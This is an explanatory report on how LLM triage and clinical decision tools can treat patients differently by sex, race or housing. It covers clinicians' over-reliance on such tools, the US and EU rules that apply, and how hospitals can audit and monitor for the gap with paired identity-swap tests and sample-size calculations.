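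Goh and colleagues conclude that AI assistance improved decisions without adding bias. That holds for this case, but the prepared advice was the same for both patients, so the trial couldn't test whether physicians would correct biased advice. There is some reason to doubt they would, since only 12% initially chose the recommended triage option, aspirin and a referral to the emergency department. A physician who would have sent the patient home is unlikely to object when a model recommends the same.

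#### What makes clinicians less likely to defer

Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that physicians deferred more to a model when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. A hospital could therefore have the nurse record a level before seeing the model's, although the model would then save less time.

Warnings also seem to help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of warned participants reported noticing errors in an AI's classifications, compared with 81.6% of the others. The warning also reduced how much of the AI's bias participants acquired. But both groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong, so the warning did not clearly improve their judgment of how much to trust it.

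Too much distrust is also harmful. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found ten that described over-reliance or related biases, but others in which clinicians dismissed useful alerts. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, help from DeepSeek-R1 reduced junior doctors' most common error in classifying deposits in the neck arteries from 88 readings to 21. It also turned 33 correct readings out of 800 into wrong ones. If a hospital told its doctors to ignore the model, it would prevent these new errors but lose the larger reduction in existing ones.

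Those 33 errors occurred mostly where the report was ambiguous or the case lay between two categories. Changing the patient's identity is also most likely to alter the triage level in borderline cases, so clinicians may be least able to correct the model in the cases where its bias is most likely to change the result.

### Why one patient at a time isn't enough

Suppose a model assigns a 60-year-old woman with chest pain to level 3 but would have assigned a man with the same notes to level 2. The difference between the two answers is the evidence of bias, but the model produced only the woman's, so the nurse can't compare them. The patient's pulse and blood pressure are near normal, the model's explanation cites both, and many experienced nurses would also have chosen level 3, so the nurse has no reason to object.

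The nurse might still hope to notice a pattern over time. Suppose a model with DeepSeek's tilt in *EquiTriage* (4.4 per 100) puts 40% of men at level 2 or higher but only 35.6% of equally ill women. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% threshold, the nurse would need records of

7.84 × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.356 × 0.644) / 0.044² ≈ 1,900 patients of each sex

At 40 patients a shift, seeing 3,800 patients would take 95 shifts. The calculation also assumes that the men and women are equally ill. In a real department they differ in age and complaint, so even a careful nurse couldn't tell whether a gap came from the model or from the patients. A paired audit avoids that problem and would need only about 500 cases for the same chance of detecting the skew.

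Doctors may also fail to learn from outcomes that contradict a model. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), 105 physicians each treated 60 invented patients. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in each group 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the physicians learned whether the patient had recovered.

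Physicians still gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others, a large effect (0.91 standard deviations). For every 30 patients with the unfavourable label, about ten fewer got the drug than among 30 with the favourable one, which would mean about five fewer recoveries. Physicians who considered the AI more reliable were no more likely to follow its labels, so doubting the AI did little to protect patients. In another experiment, where the drug had no effect on anyone, 118 physicians gave it to 78% of the patients with the favourable label and 37% of the others.

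These physicians knew nothing about each patient except the label, so relying on it at first was reasonable. In practice, doctors can weigh a model's advice against symptoms and test results, but they rarely get such clear feedback. A triage nurse may never learn what happened to a patient after admission, and a research coordinator never sees the outcome for someone the screening tool left out.

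### What the law requires

The table summarises three sets of rules for these tools. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | By when | Is a vendor's fairness statement enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 rule (US) | Hospitals and others receiving federal health funds | Look for and reduce the risk of discrimination from decision tools | 1 May 2025 | No |
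| AI Act (EU) | Vendors of emergency triage systems, and hospitals using them | Vendors assess risks and document performance; hospitals oversee and monitor use | 2 August 2026 as enacted; up to December 2027 under a proposed delay | No |
| FDA guidance on decision support (US) | Software makers | Determine whether the product is a medical device and, if so, meet device rules | No single deadline; revised in January 2026 | No |

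#### The American rule on discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explicitly applied this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers both software and paper triage flowcharts, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*.

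Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of those traits as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Ordinary clinical notes usually include the patient's age and sex, so the duty probably covers a language model that reads them. If those details were hidden from a tool, the hospital might not have to investigate it, but the ban on discrimination would still apply.

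The duty falls on the hospital, so a vendor can't meet it by issuing a statement. When HHS issued the rule, it said it would consider what a developer had told the hospital about possible discrimination and whether the hospital had its own method of evaluating tools. A vendor's statement is therefore useful evidence, but a hospital that relied on it alone would have a weak defence.

The rule is still in force except for its gender-identity provisions, which a federal court struck down in October 2025. A notice from HHS (2026) confirmed in June that the other provisions remain. How actively HHS will enforce them is less certain. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* pointed to changing policy priorities, a reorganised department and the removal of online compliance resources.

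In 2026 HHS also stopped using disparate impact to determine racial discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another. The algorithm that used cost to measure illness fits that description, because race was not one of its inputs. A model that changes its recommendation when only the patient's race changes is closer to ordinary unequal treatment, which remains unlawful. It is unclear how HHS's change affects the decision-tool rule, which has its own wording.

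The rule does not cover some of the largest differences in the audits, because homelessness, income and insurance status are not on its list of protected traits. A hospital that let a model rank homeless patients last for trials would break the rule only if the practice also discriminated on a listed ground, such as disability.

Hospitals may also get less information from vendors than before. Another federal rule from 2024 required makers of certified record software to disclose how they had developed and tested predictive tools, including for fairness. HHS proposed removing that requirement in December 2025. It finalised a narrower package in October 2026 (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*). A hospital that wants those details should require them in its purchase contract.

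#### The European AI Act

The AI Act lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. Vendors must examine their data for possible bias, manage the system's risks, and tell users how well it performs, including for specific groups where appropriate. They must also design it so that people can oversee it and stay aware that they may rely on it too much.

Hospitals must follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. Public hospitals, and private ones that provide public services, must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it.

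The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. A hospital buying a triage system should confirm which date applies.

The Act requires the vendor to have technical documentation that authorities can inspect, so a general claim of fairness would not be enough. For triage systems that are not also medical devices, however, the vendor normally assesses its own compliance. The Act also sets no maximum gap between groups. A vendor could document a difference between women and men, explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and still conclude that the product complies.

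A hospital's oversight is limited by its staff's ability to question the results. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* observes that hospitals seldom require or test the skills clinicians need to check whether a tool performs differently for different groups. Appointing a nurse to oversee the tool would therefore achieve little if that nurse sees only individual recommendations.

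The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't name trial matching or treatment advice. They can still be high-risk if the software is a medical device that needs an outside assessment under European device law.

#### FDA guidance on decision support

Since 2016, American law has exempted some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must work with medical information, support a health professional's decision, and not analyse medical images or signals. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software. The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in non-binding guidance, which places the burden on the software maker rather than the hospital.

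The 2022 version treated software for time-critical decisions as a device, partly because a clinician in a hurry can't properly review its reasoning. This would cover much of emergency triage. The January 2026 revision gave makers more freedom to offer a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, so a triage vendor needs to check its product against the newer text. Software for patients, such as a consumer chatbot, can't use this exemption because it doesn't support a professional's decision.

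A fairness statement does not affect whether software qualifies for the exemption. The maker of a device that needs FDA review must provide evidence that the device is safe and effective. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommended that makers report how their devices perform for different groups of patients. An exempt product can reach hospitals without this review.

The exemption depends on whether the clinician can judge the reasons for a recommendation. This requirement gives little protection against demographic bias, because models' stated reasons almost never mention the patient's race or sex.

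## How should a hospital monitor for the gap?

A hospital can write its principle of fairness as a testable rule, run local cases through the assistant with the patient's identity changed, and check the results against the rule. It also needs figures on outcomes, clinicians' responses and patients who never reach the system, because these tests can't reveal problems in those areas. Researchers and hospitals have tried most of these steps separately, but no hospital seems to have published results from all of them together.

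Complaints are a poor way to monitor for the gap because neither patients nor nurses are well placed to see how the assistant would have treated someone else. Patient-safety systems usually rely on clinicians, patients or relatives to notice that something went wrong, and Duke-Margolis' *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) warns that these systems struggle to detect the risks of AI.

### Write the principle as a rule that can fail

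The rule "Decide on clinical need" is too vague to test until the hospital lists what counts as need. For each decision, the rule should state which attributes may change the recommendation, in which situations, and in which direction. The table gives an example for emergency triage.

| Attribute | Permitted effect on urgency | What a paired audit should find |
|---|---|---|
| Name, race | None | No more changes than the retest floor, and no tilt |
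| Sex | Pregnancy and pelvic causes of abdominal pain; extra caution with women's chest pain | No tilt in other complaints, and none against women in chest pain |
| Age | Wherever the triage handbook or local guidelines give an age rule | Changes only where a rule applies |
| Housing, insurance | None, though housing may affect discharge plans | No tilt in urgency |

If clinicians think the assistant should account for pulse oximeters that miss low oxygen in Black patients, they can make an exception that lets race raise urgency only for breathing problems. An auditor could then distinguish that correction from a general shift in urgency by race.

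A hospital should also test attributes that discrimination law does not protect. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI and found that 90% defined groups by protected characteristics, while only 19% used socioeconomic factors. A hospital that followed most of these studies would not test for homelessness, which produced some of the largest differences in the published audits.

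The hospital should also write down and date the rule and its thresholds before anyone sees a result. Young and Matthews set most of their criteria in advance but replaced one after a pilot because the first two models already passed it. They disclosed the change and had good reason for it. A hospital that has already paid for a tool has a stronger motive to move a threshold, and a dated document makes that harder.

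### Measure the noise, then test the whole system

A hospital can measure the retest floor by running several hundred local cases twice, with the same model version, settings and hosting service that its clinicians will use. Young and Matthews found two changes in 499 pairs, which is compatible with a true floor from 0.05% to 1.4%. If a hospital found 20 changes in 500 pairs, its estimated floor would be 4%, with a 95% interval from 2.6% to 6.1%. That estimate is precise enough to interpret a flip rate of 12%, but not one of 6%, which falls inside the interval.

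Next, the paired audit should cover everything between the patient's record and the clinician's screen: the prompt, any notes the system retrieves, any team of models, and the software that extracts the final answer. Wang and colleagues call this a cross-version audit, in which the auditor runs the full system once for each version of the patient and compares the final decisions. If the system retrieves old notes, the auditor must change the identity in those too, so that a male version of the patient doesn't have earlier notes describing a woman.

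A hospital should check every output that clinicians can see. In one of the team arrangements that Wang and colleagues tested, the agents began to favour imaging for men during the discussion, but the difference had disappeared by the final decision. That difference might affect patients if doctors could also see the discussion, though it would not if they saw only the final decision.

Tests should also present information in the order it arrives in real use. Gibson and colleagues found that a late detail often had a different effect when the model could see its earlier answer, so an assistant that updates its advice as staff add notes needs testing in the same sequence.

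Local cases should include enough patients with each important complaint, even if that makes the sample unlike the waiting room. The auditor can correct for this afterwards. Suppose the net tilt against women is 6 per 100 for chest pain and 1 per 100 for everything else. If half the audited cases are chest pain, the average tilt is 3.5. In the Boston department, chest pain accounted for 8% of visits, so the figure for a department like that one would be

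0.08 × 6 + 0.92 × 1 = 1.4 per 100

The lower figure estimates the effect on the whole department, and the figure for chest pain shows where to look for harm.

### How many cases does an audit need?

Only flipped pairs carry information about direction, so the calculation starts with them. If the true directional ratio is r, the share of flips that go against the disadvantaged group is q = r / (r + 1). An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting the imbalance, at the usual 5% significance level, needs about

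flipped pairs = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(q(1 − q))) / (q − 0.5))²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. For a ratio of 2 to 1, q is 2/3 and the formula gives 68.2, which rounds up to 69 flipped pairs. The audit therefore needs about 690 cases if 10% of pairs flip, or 1,380 if 5% do.

The required audit size rises quickly when the imbalance is smaller or the auditor makes more comparisons. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. For their comparisons between models, Young and Matthews corrected for this by dividing the 5% threshold by 20, which lowered it to 0.25%. The table shows how the same correction affects the size of an audit.

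| Ratio to detect | Flipped pairs, one comparison | Cases at a 10% flip rate | Flipped pairs, 20 comparisons | Cases at a 10% flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 29 | 290 | 57 | 570 |
| 2 to 1 | 69 | 690 | 132 | 1,320 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 194 | 1,940 | 371 | 3,710 |
| 1.25 to 1 | 634 | 6,340 | 1,207 | 12,070 |

Random variation in the assistant's answers raises the number of cases needed again. Suppose 10% of all pairs flip. Noise accounts for 4% and splits evenly, while the other 6% split 2 to 1 against women. In total, 6% of pairs flip against women and 4% against men. The auditor sees a ratio of 1.5 instead of 2, and needs 1,940 cases to detect it instead of 690. Running each version several times and taking the most common answer would remove some of the noise.

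A hospital with few Asian patients can still test whether the assistant treats them differently from white patients, by describing the patients in 690 of its cases as Asian in one version and white in the other. But it needs real Asian patients to find out whether a bias against women is worse among Asian women. Asian patients made up 4.4% of the Boston visits, and at that rate, collecting 690 of their cases would take about 15,700 visits.

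DeepSeek's results show why such comparisons need large samples. Its ratio was 2.79 for Hispanic patients and 1.92 for Black patients, which Young and Matthews treat as a reason to report each group separately. But if their sample had roughly the department's racial mix, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Repeated runs of the same case don't replace new cases. When the models in the study by Wang and colleagues answered alone, between 6.2% and 10.6% of their decisions changed with the patient's race, and these changes favoured the Black version 2.4 to 9 times as often as the other version. Each model's figures come from 1,440 comparisons, but these covered only 120 patients, whom the model assessed 12 times each. The figures are therefore reliable for those patients but less certain for others.

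Tools that produce a score need a different calculation. To estimate an average shift to within a margin ε, Gibson and colleagues used

number of runs = (1.96 × s / ε)²

where s is how much the shift typically varies from run to run. Their pilot gave values of s up to 0.031 on a probability scale, so 20 runs per condition were enough for a margin of about 0.014. A hospital would need more, because shifts vary between patients as well as between runs.

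An audit that finds no difference still has a margin of error. With 690 cases and a 10% flip rate, the margin on the net tilt is about 2.4 per 100, so a result of zero would be compatible with a tilt of 2 per 100 in either direction. Narrowing the margin to 1 per 100 takes about 3,800 cases. A hospital should plan for the larger number if it wants to say that its tool treats women and men alike, rather than only that its audit found no difference.

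### Rerun real cases out of clinicians' sight

An audit before launch can't show how the assistant behaves once staff start writing notes for it to read. Young and Matthews recommend continuing paired tests in production, with a dashboard that tracks flip rates for each group. A hospital can do this by saving the exact input behind a sample of real recommendations and running it through the assistant again later.

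The hospital would run each saved case three times, twice unchanged and once with the identity changed. Comparing the two unchanged runs keeps the retest floor up to date. The hospital should compare the altered run with one of these new runs, not with the original recommendation, because the vendor may have changed the model since. To reach 690 cases in a quarter, the hospital would sample about eight cases a day, which means 24 extra runs a day.

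The altered record must never reach the patient's real chart, where a nurse could mistake it for a correction. If the assistant can order tests or send alerts, the rerun must use a copy of the record system with those functions disconnected. Results should go to the audit team, not to the clinicians treating the patient, who would otherwise see two recommendations without knowing which to use.

Frequent checks bring back the problem of multiple comparisons. Twelve monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the tool is fair. For similar reasons, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should treat monitoring as formal hypothesis testing instead of relying on the manual, sporadic checks common now. A hospital could use a stricter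 threshold each month, or review the data monthly and test only once a quarter.

### Collect what paired tests can't show

#### Outcomes

The hospital should compare later outcomes, such as admission, intensive care or death, between groups of patients whom the assistant gave the same level. This tests calibration and can reveal records that skew the model's ratings of one group. Outcome data arrive slowly, and sometimes not at all. Outcomes also depend partly on human decisions. If doctors admit fewer Black patients than equally ill white patients, the assistant will appear from admission rates to overrate how ill Black patients are.

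#### Overrides

Young and Matthews recommend logs that link each recommendation to the level the nurse finally chose. Suppose the assistant puts 1,000 women and 1,000 men at level 3, and nurses move 80 of the women and 40 of the men up to level 2. If half of the patients they moved in each group later need admission, the assistant probably underrated more women than men, and the nurses caught some of those errors. If a much smaller share of the women they moved than of the men need admission, the nurses may be overcautious with women. A low override rate doesn't prove that the assistant's recommendations are good, because clinicians often accept wrong advice.

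#### Patients who never reach the system

When preparing their cases, Young and Matthews excluded 6,155 visits by patients who left the Boston department without being seen. If one group leaves more often because it waits longer, an audit of the remaining visits will miss that difference.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, technology companies and patient advocates, includes a measure for the same problem in its framework for testing tools that match patients to clinical trials. The measure, called the representativeness ratio, divides a group's share of trial participants by its share of the people who have the disease. If 20% of a hospital's heart failure patients are Black but only 12% of its trial participants are, the ratio is 0.6.

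A low ratio doesn't show where patients were left out, so the hospital should calculate it at every stage. In this example, Black patients might make up 19% of the records the tool searched, 18% of the patients it proposed and 12% of those staff called. Most of the drop would then have occurred when staff decided whom to call.

### Decide in advance what happens next

#### When to test again

A hospital should run a new paired audit whenever the model, the prompt, the hosting service or the retrieved documents change, or when its patients change, such as after it opens a clinic for refugees. Vendors don't always announce updates, but the hospital can detect many of them by running the same 100 cases every week and comparing the answers with a saved set. If 2% of answers differ on a retest when nothing has changed, it should expect about two differences each week. Seven or more would occur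 by chance less than 1% of the time and would justify a call to the vendor.

Updates that improve a tool overall can still widen a gap. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, built models to predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, and checked them every quarter against ten years of records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The models didn't use race. The pneumonia model became less accurate for everyone, but the decline was steeper for Black patients. Updating it improved accuracy for both Black and white patients but didn't close the gap. In other cases, updates narrowed or widened a gap.

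The researchers studied conventional prediction models rather than language models, and they worked from past records. Their study is still the best evidence that one fairness check before launch is not enough. It also shows the limits of outcome data. Even with 1.57 million operations, they could compare only Black and white patients by race. Asian and Pacific Islander patients had about 500 operations a quarter, which would mean about five deaths at a death rate of 1%.

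#### Thresholds

Whether a tool passes can depend on the measure used. Young and Matthews accepted a difference of less than five percentage points between the shares of women and men given one of the two most urgent levels. All five of their models passed with the ordinary prompt, including DeepSeek, whose difference was 2.4 points. Their flip-rate threshold for systematic bias flags only Nemotron, so neither measure flags DeepSeek, the model with the strongest tilt against women.

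A hospital could set a threshold on the net tilt, which converts directly into a number of patients. If DeepSeek's tilt of 4.4 per 100 held in a department that sees 20,000 women a year, about 880 more women would get a less urgent level than would get a more urgent one, purely because of their sex. The hospital could investigate whenever the 95% interval for the tilt excludes zero, and suspend the tool when the tilt passes a limit the hospital has set. The limit should be lower for moves between levels 2 and 3, which affect patients who may deteriorate while they wait. The voluntary playbook from NIST, the US standards agency, leaves the choice of limit to organisations, but advises them to document how they chose their risk tolerance and to review it as monitoring results come in.

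#### Who can switch it off

Someone outside the department that uses the tool needs the power to suspend it, because that department has come to depend on it. The Digital Medicine Society recommends a named steward for each model, a safety board, and a fixed sequence of pausing, recalibrating and retiring. *Project Management and AI Portfolio Governance*, an online guide, goes further and proposes a committee that could withdraw a failing tool without the consent of the department that introduced it. A hospital can realistically suspend a tool only if staff can still work without it. Young and Matthews suggest returning to unaided human triage when agreement between the model and clinicians is low.

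Hospitals do switch tools off. Davis and colleagues cite a sepsis model that issued 43% more alerts in the early months of the Covid pandemic, when the mix of patients changed, and was out of use for a time. A surge in alerts is hard to ignore, but a hospital will suspend a tool over a bias that affects a few patients per 100 only if someone is measuring that bias.

A pilot in Oman plans a narrower response for its tool, which predicts which children with type 1 diabetes will keep using a glucose monitor. Every six months, a committee will review the tool's performance by sex, age, region and type of insulin treatment. According to *An AI-Assisted Tool to Predict Continuous Glucose Monitor Adherence in Children*, if the researchers find a meaningful disparity in any group, they will pause the tool's output for that group while they recalibrate the model. This protects the group from bad predictions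 but also denies it any benefit from the tool. In triage, where patients compete for the same staff, pausing the tool for one group would mean ranking patients in the same queue by two different methods, so suspending it for everyone is safer.

#### What to record

For each recommendation, the hospital should log the model version, prompt, settings, retrieved notes and the clinician's final decision. It should also keep an audit file containing the rule, the thresholds, every result (including those that found no difference) and what it did about each one. If the file leaves out the null results, a later reader can't tell whether a significant finding came from a single test or was the only one in 20.

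### What the voluntary frameworks cover

In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and CHAI published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. They advise hospitals to ask vendors how they evaluated bias, to name the people responsible for monitoring, and to check tools that influence clinical decisions more often than they check administrative tools. They want vendors to report updates that might require an unplanned check. They also advise hospitals to treat biased outputs as patient safety events and share the details confidentially with other hospitals. For a triage assistant, the reported event would usually have to be an audit result rather than a single recommendation.

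*New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA*, summarises the advice on bias as getting the vendor's data, testing on local data and auditing regularly. The advice supports the procedure described here but does not specify a method, a sample size or a limit.

The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification with standards for reducing bias and monitoring performance. The certification covers the hospital's arrangements and doesn't validate individual tools, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. A certified hospital could therefore still use a triage assistant that underrates women.

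CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for trial matching includes the representativeness ratio, demographic parity (equal rates of matching across groups) and equalized odds (equal error rates across groups). The last two can catch gaps caused by missing data, which paired audits don't detect. But all of the framework's fairness measures compare different people, so a hospital that follows it should add a paired audit, which runs the same patient with the identity changed.

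### What hospitals have done so far

Monitoring of any kind is still uncommon. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after launch. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) reports that most AI systems used in radiology lack robust performance monitoring.

Stanford Health Care has one of the more developed programmes. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan et al., 2025) describes monitoring plans that specify what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what they must do. The plans cover whether the system runs properly, stays accurate and still benefits clinicians and patients. Fairness isn't a separate heading, so a hospital that adopts the framework should write group comparisons into each plan. According to the software vendor Censinet,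 Stanford also tracks how often clinicians accept or override a tool that flags unnecessary laboratory tests.

The fullest published fairness check of a live tool concerns CHARTwatch, which uses conventional machine learning to warn staff when a patient on a general medical ward may be about to deteriorate. In *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model*, Colacci and colleagues compared its predictions, the care that followed and patients' outcomes across groups. The tool detected deterioration about equally well in every group they measured, though it gave more false alarms for the oldest patients. Deaths among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%, with no significant differences between groups.

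The care that followed did differ. After the launch, the share of homeless patients with a new code status order, which records whether staff should attempt resuscitation, rose from 2.7% to 27.5%. The share among other patients did not change significantly. The trade report treats the increase as progress, because staff may previously have neglected to discuss resuscitation with homeless patients. That is plausible, but staff could also have become quicker to limit treatment for homeless patients. The hospital would have to read the orders to find out. An audit of the model alone would have missed the change, because it occurred in how staff acted after the alert.

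The evaluation also lacked some data needed for a fairness check. The hospital had no reliable records of race or language, so the researchers used the make-up of each patient's neighbourhood as a proxy. They had no data on how clinicians responded to individual alerts, and too few patients died for them to examine combined groups such as older homeless women.

Hospitals can run their own checks to fill gaps in what vendors report. Hundreds of hospitals use Epic's Deterioration Index, but the company doesn't report its performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex, according to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*. When Byrd and colleagues (2023) tested the index on patients from eight hospitals in the American Midwest, their measures of bias were 14% worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients and 19% worse for patients who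 chose not to disclose their ethnicity. A hospital that excludes patients with missing ethnicity from its analysis would miss the second finding.

The table shows how far each step of the procedure has got.

| Step | Closest published example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Retest floor | Young and Matthews, 500 cases run twice | Tried in research |
| Paired audit of a whole system | Wang and colleagues, 120 past cases | Tried in research |
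| Reruns of live cases with identity changed | Young and Matthews recommend it | Proposal |
| Performance and outcomes by group | CHARTwatch, Deterioration Index | Tried in hospitals |
| Clinician overrides | Stanford's laboratory test tool | Tried, without published results by group |
| Named metrics, dates and people | Keyes and colleagues | In use at Stanford |
| Pausing a tool because of a group difference | Glucose monitor pilot in Oman | Planned |

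### Do altered patients make sense?

Changing one detail can produce a very unlikely patient, such as a man with a past hysterectomy. The model might then react to the contradiction rather than to the patient's sex. A hospital can exclude cases where the change makes no medical sense and have clinicians review a sample of the rest. Wang and colleagues also limited themselves to identities that appear in the original records, because they had no real outcomes to compare with any others.

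Using equal numbers of male and female patients also helps keep implausible records from distorting the net tilt. Suppose contradictions in the altered records make the model more cautious, so that it rates altered patients as more urgent. This favours the male version when the original patient was a woman, and the female version when the original was a man. If the effect is equally strong in both groups, it raises the flip rate but cancels out of the net tilt. An auditor can check by comparing the two groups, because a real bias against women will appear in both, while an effect of implausibility will change direction.

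Changing a patient's group label also can't show what the rest of the record would contain if the patient had lived as a member of that group. The altered case still tests the hospital's rule, which requires only that the label not change the advice when the record is the same.

### Do tests resemble real use?

A medical AI tool can perform much worse in a clinic than in a study. CHAI's framework cites a pooled analysis in which automatic cancer-trial matching found about 90% of suitable matches in past records. In a later test on current cases, four tools found an average of 32%. The two results come from different tools and tasks, so not all of the drop is due to live use, but a fairness result from past records might not hold in live use either.

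ChatEHR is a language model that lets Stanford clinicians ask questions about patients' records. *Lessons from deploying the ChatEHR system at Stanford Medicine* concludes that benchmark tests were insufficient for monitoring conversations that clinicians direct.

Rerunning live cases addresses much of this objection because it uses the notes that staff actually wrote. It works best for tools that give one recommendation per patient. In a conversation, a doctor's second question depends on the first answer, and the doctor might have asked something else about a different patient. The auditor can replay the recorded questions up to the first recommendation, but the altered conversation is partly invented after that.

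### What monitoring costs

Eight extra cases a day add little to a busy department's computing. Staff time costs more, because someone has to write the rule, review altered cases, link recommendations to outcomes and investigate alarms. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the effort and expense are a challenge for health systems with limited resources. CHAI's slides for community health centres in New York, published by CHCANYS, list limited data systems, small compliance teams and little bargaining power with vendors. The slides also describe the centres' patients as at higher risk of AI bias, so the places that most need monitoring are often the least able to pay for it.

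A group of small clinics using the same tool and prompt could pool their cases to reach 690 cases, or require the vendor to run the audit on cases they supply. If the assistant doesn't need patients' names or race, hiding them takes less work than monitoring their effect. Each clinic would still need to check overrides and missing patients itself, because these depend on its staff.

Monitoring also creates more copies of sensitive records. Wang and colleagues avoided sending data to outside companies by running every model on their own computers. Young and Matthews used cloud services but sent only de-identified details with invented first names. A hospital that reruns live notes can't easily remove all identifying information, so it should keep the reruns inside the system it has already approved for patient care. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend contracts that limit vendors to the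 minimum necessary data, forbid other uses and give the hospital a right to audit.

Group comparisons need data on race, language and housing, which some patients may not want to give. The hospital can hold this data separately and join it to the logs only for analysis, so that neither the assistant nor the vendor receives it. Not collecting it would protect privacy, but the hospital would then have to guess at race from a patient's neighbourhood, as the CHARTwatch researchers did.
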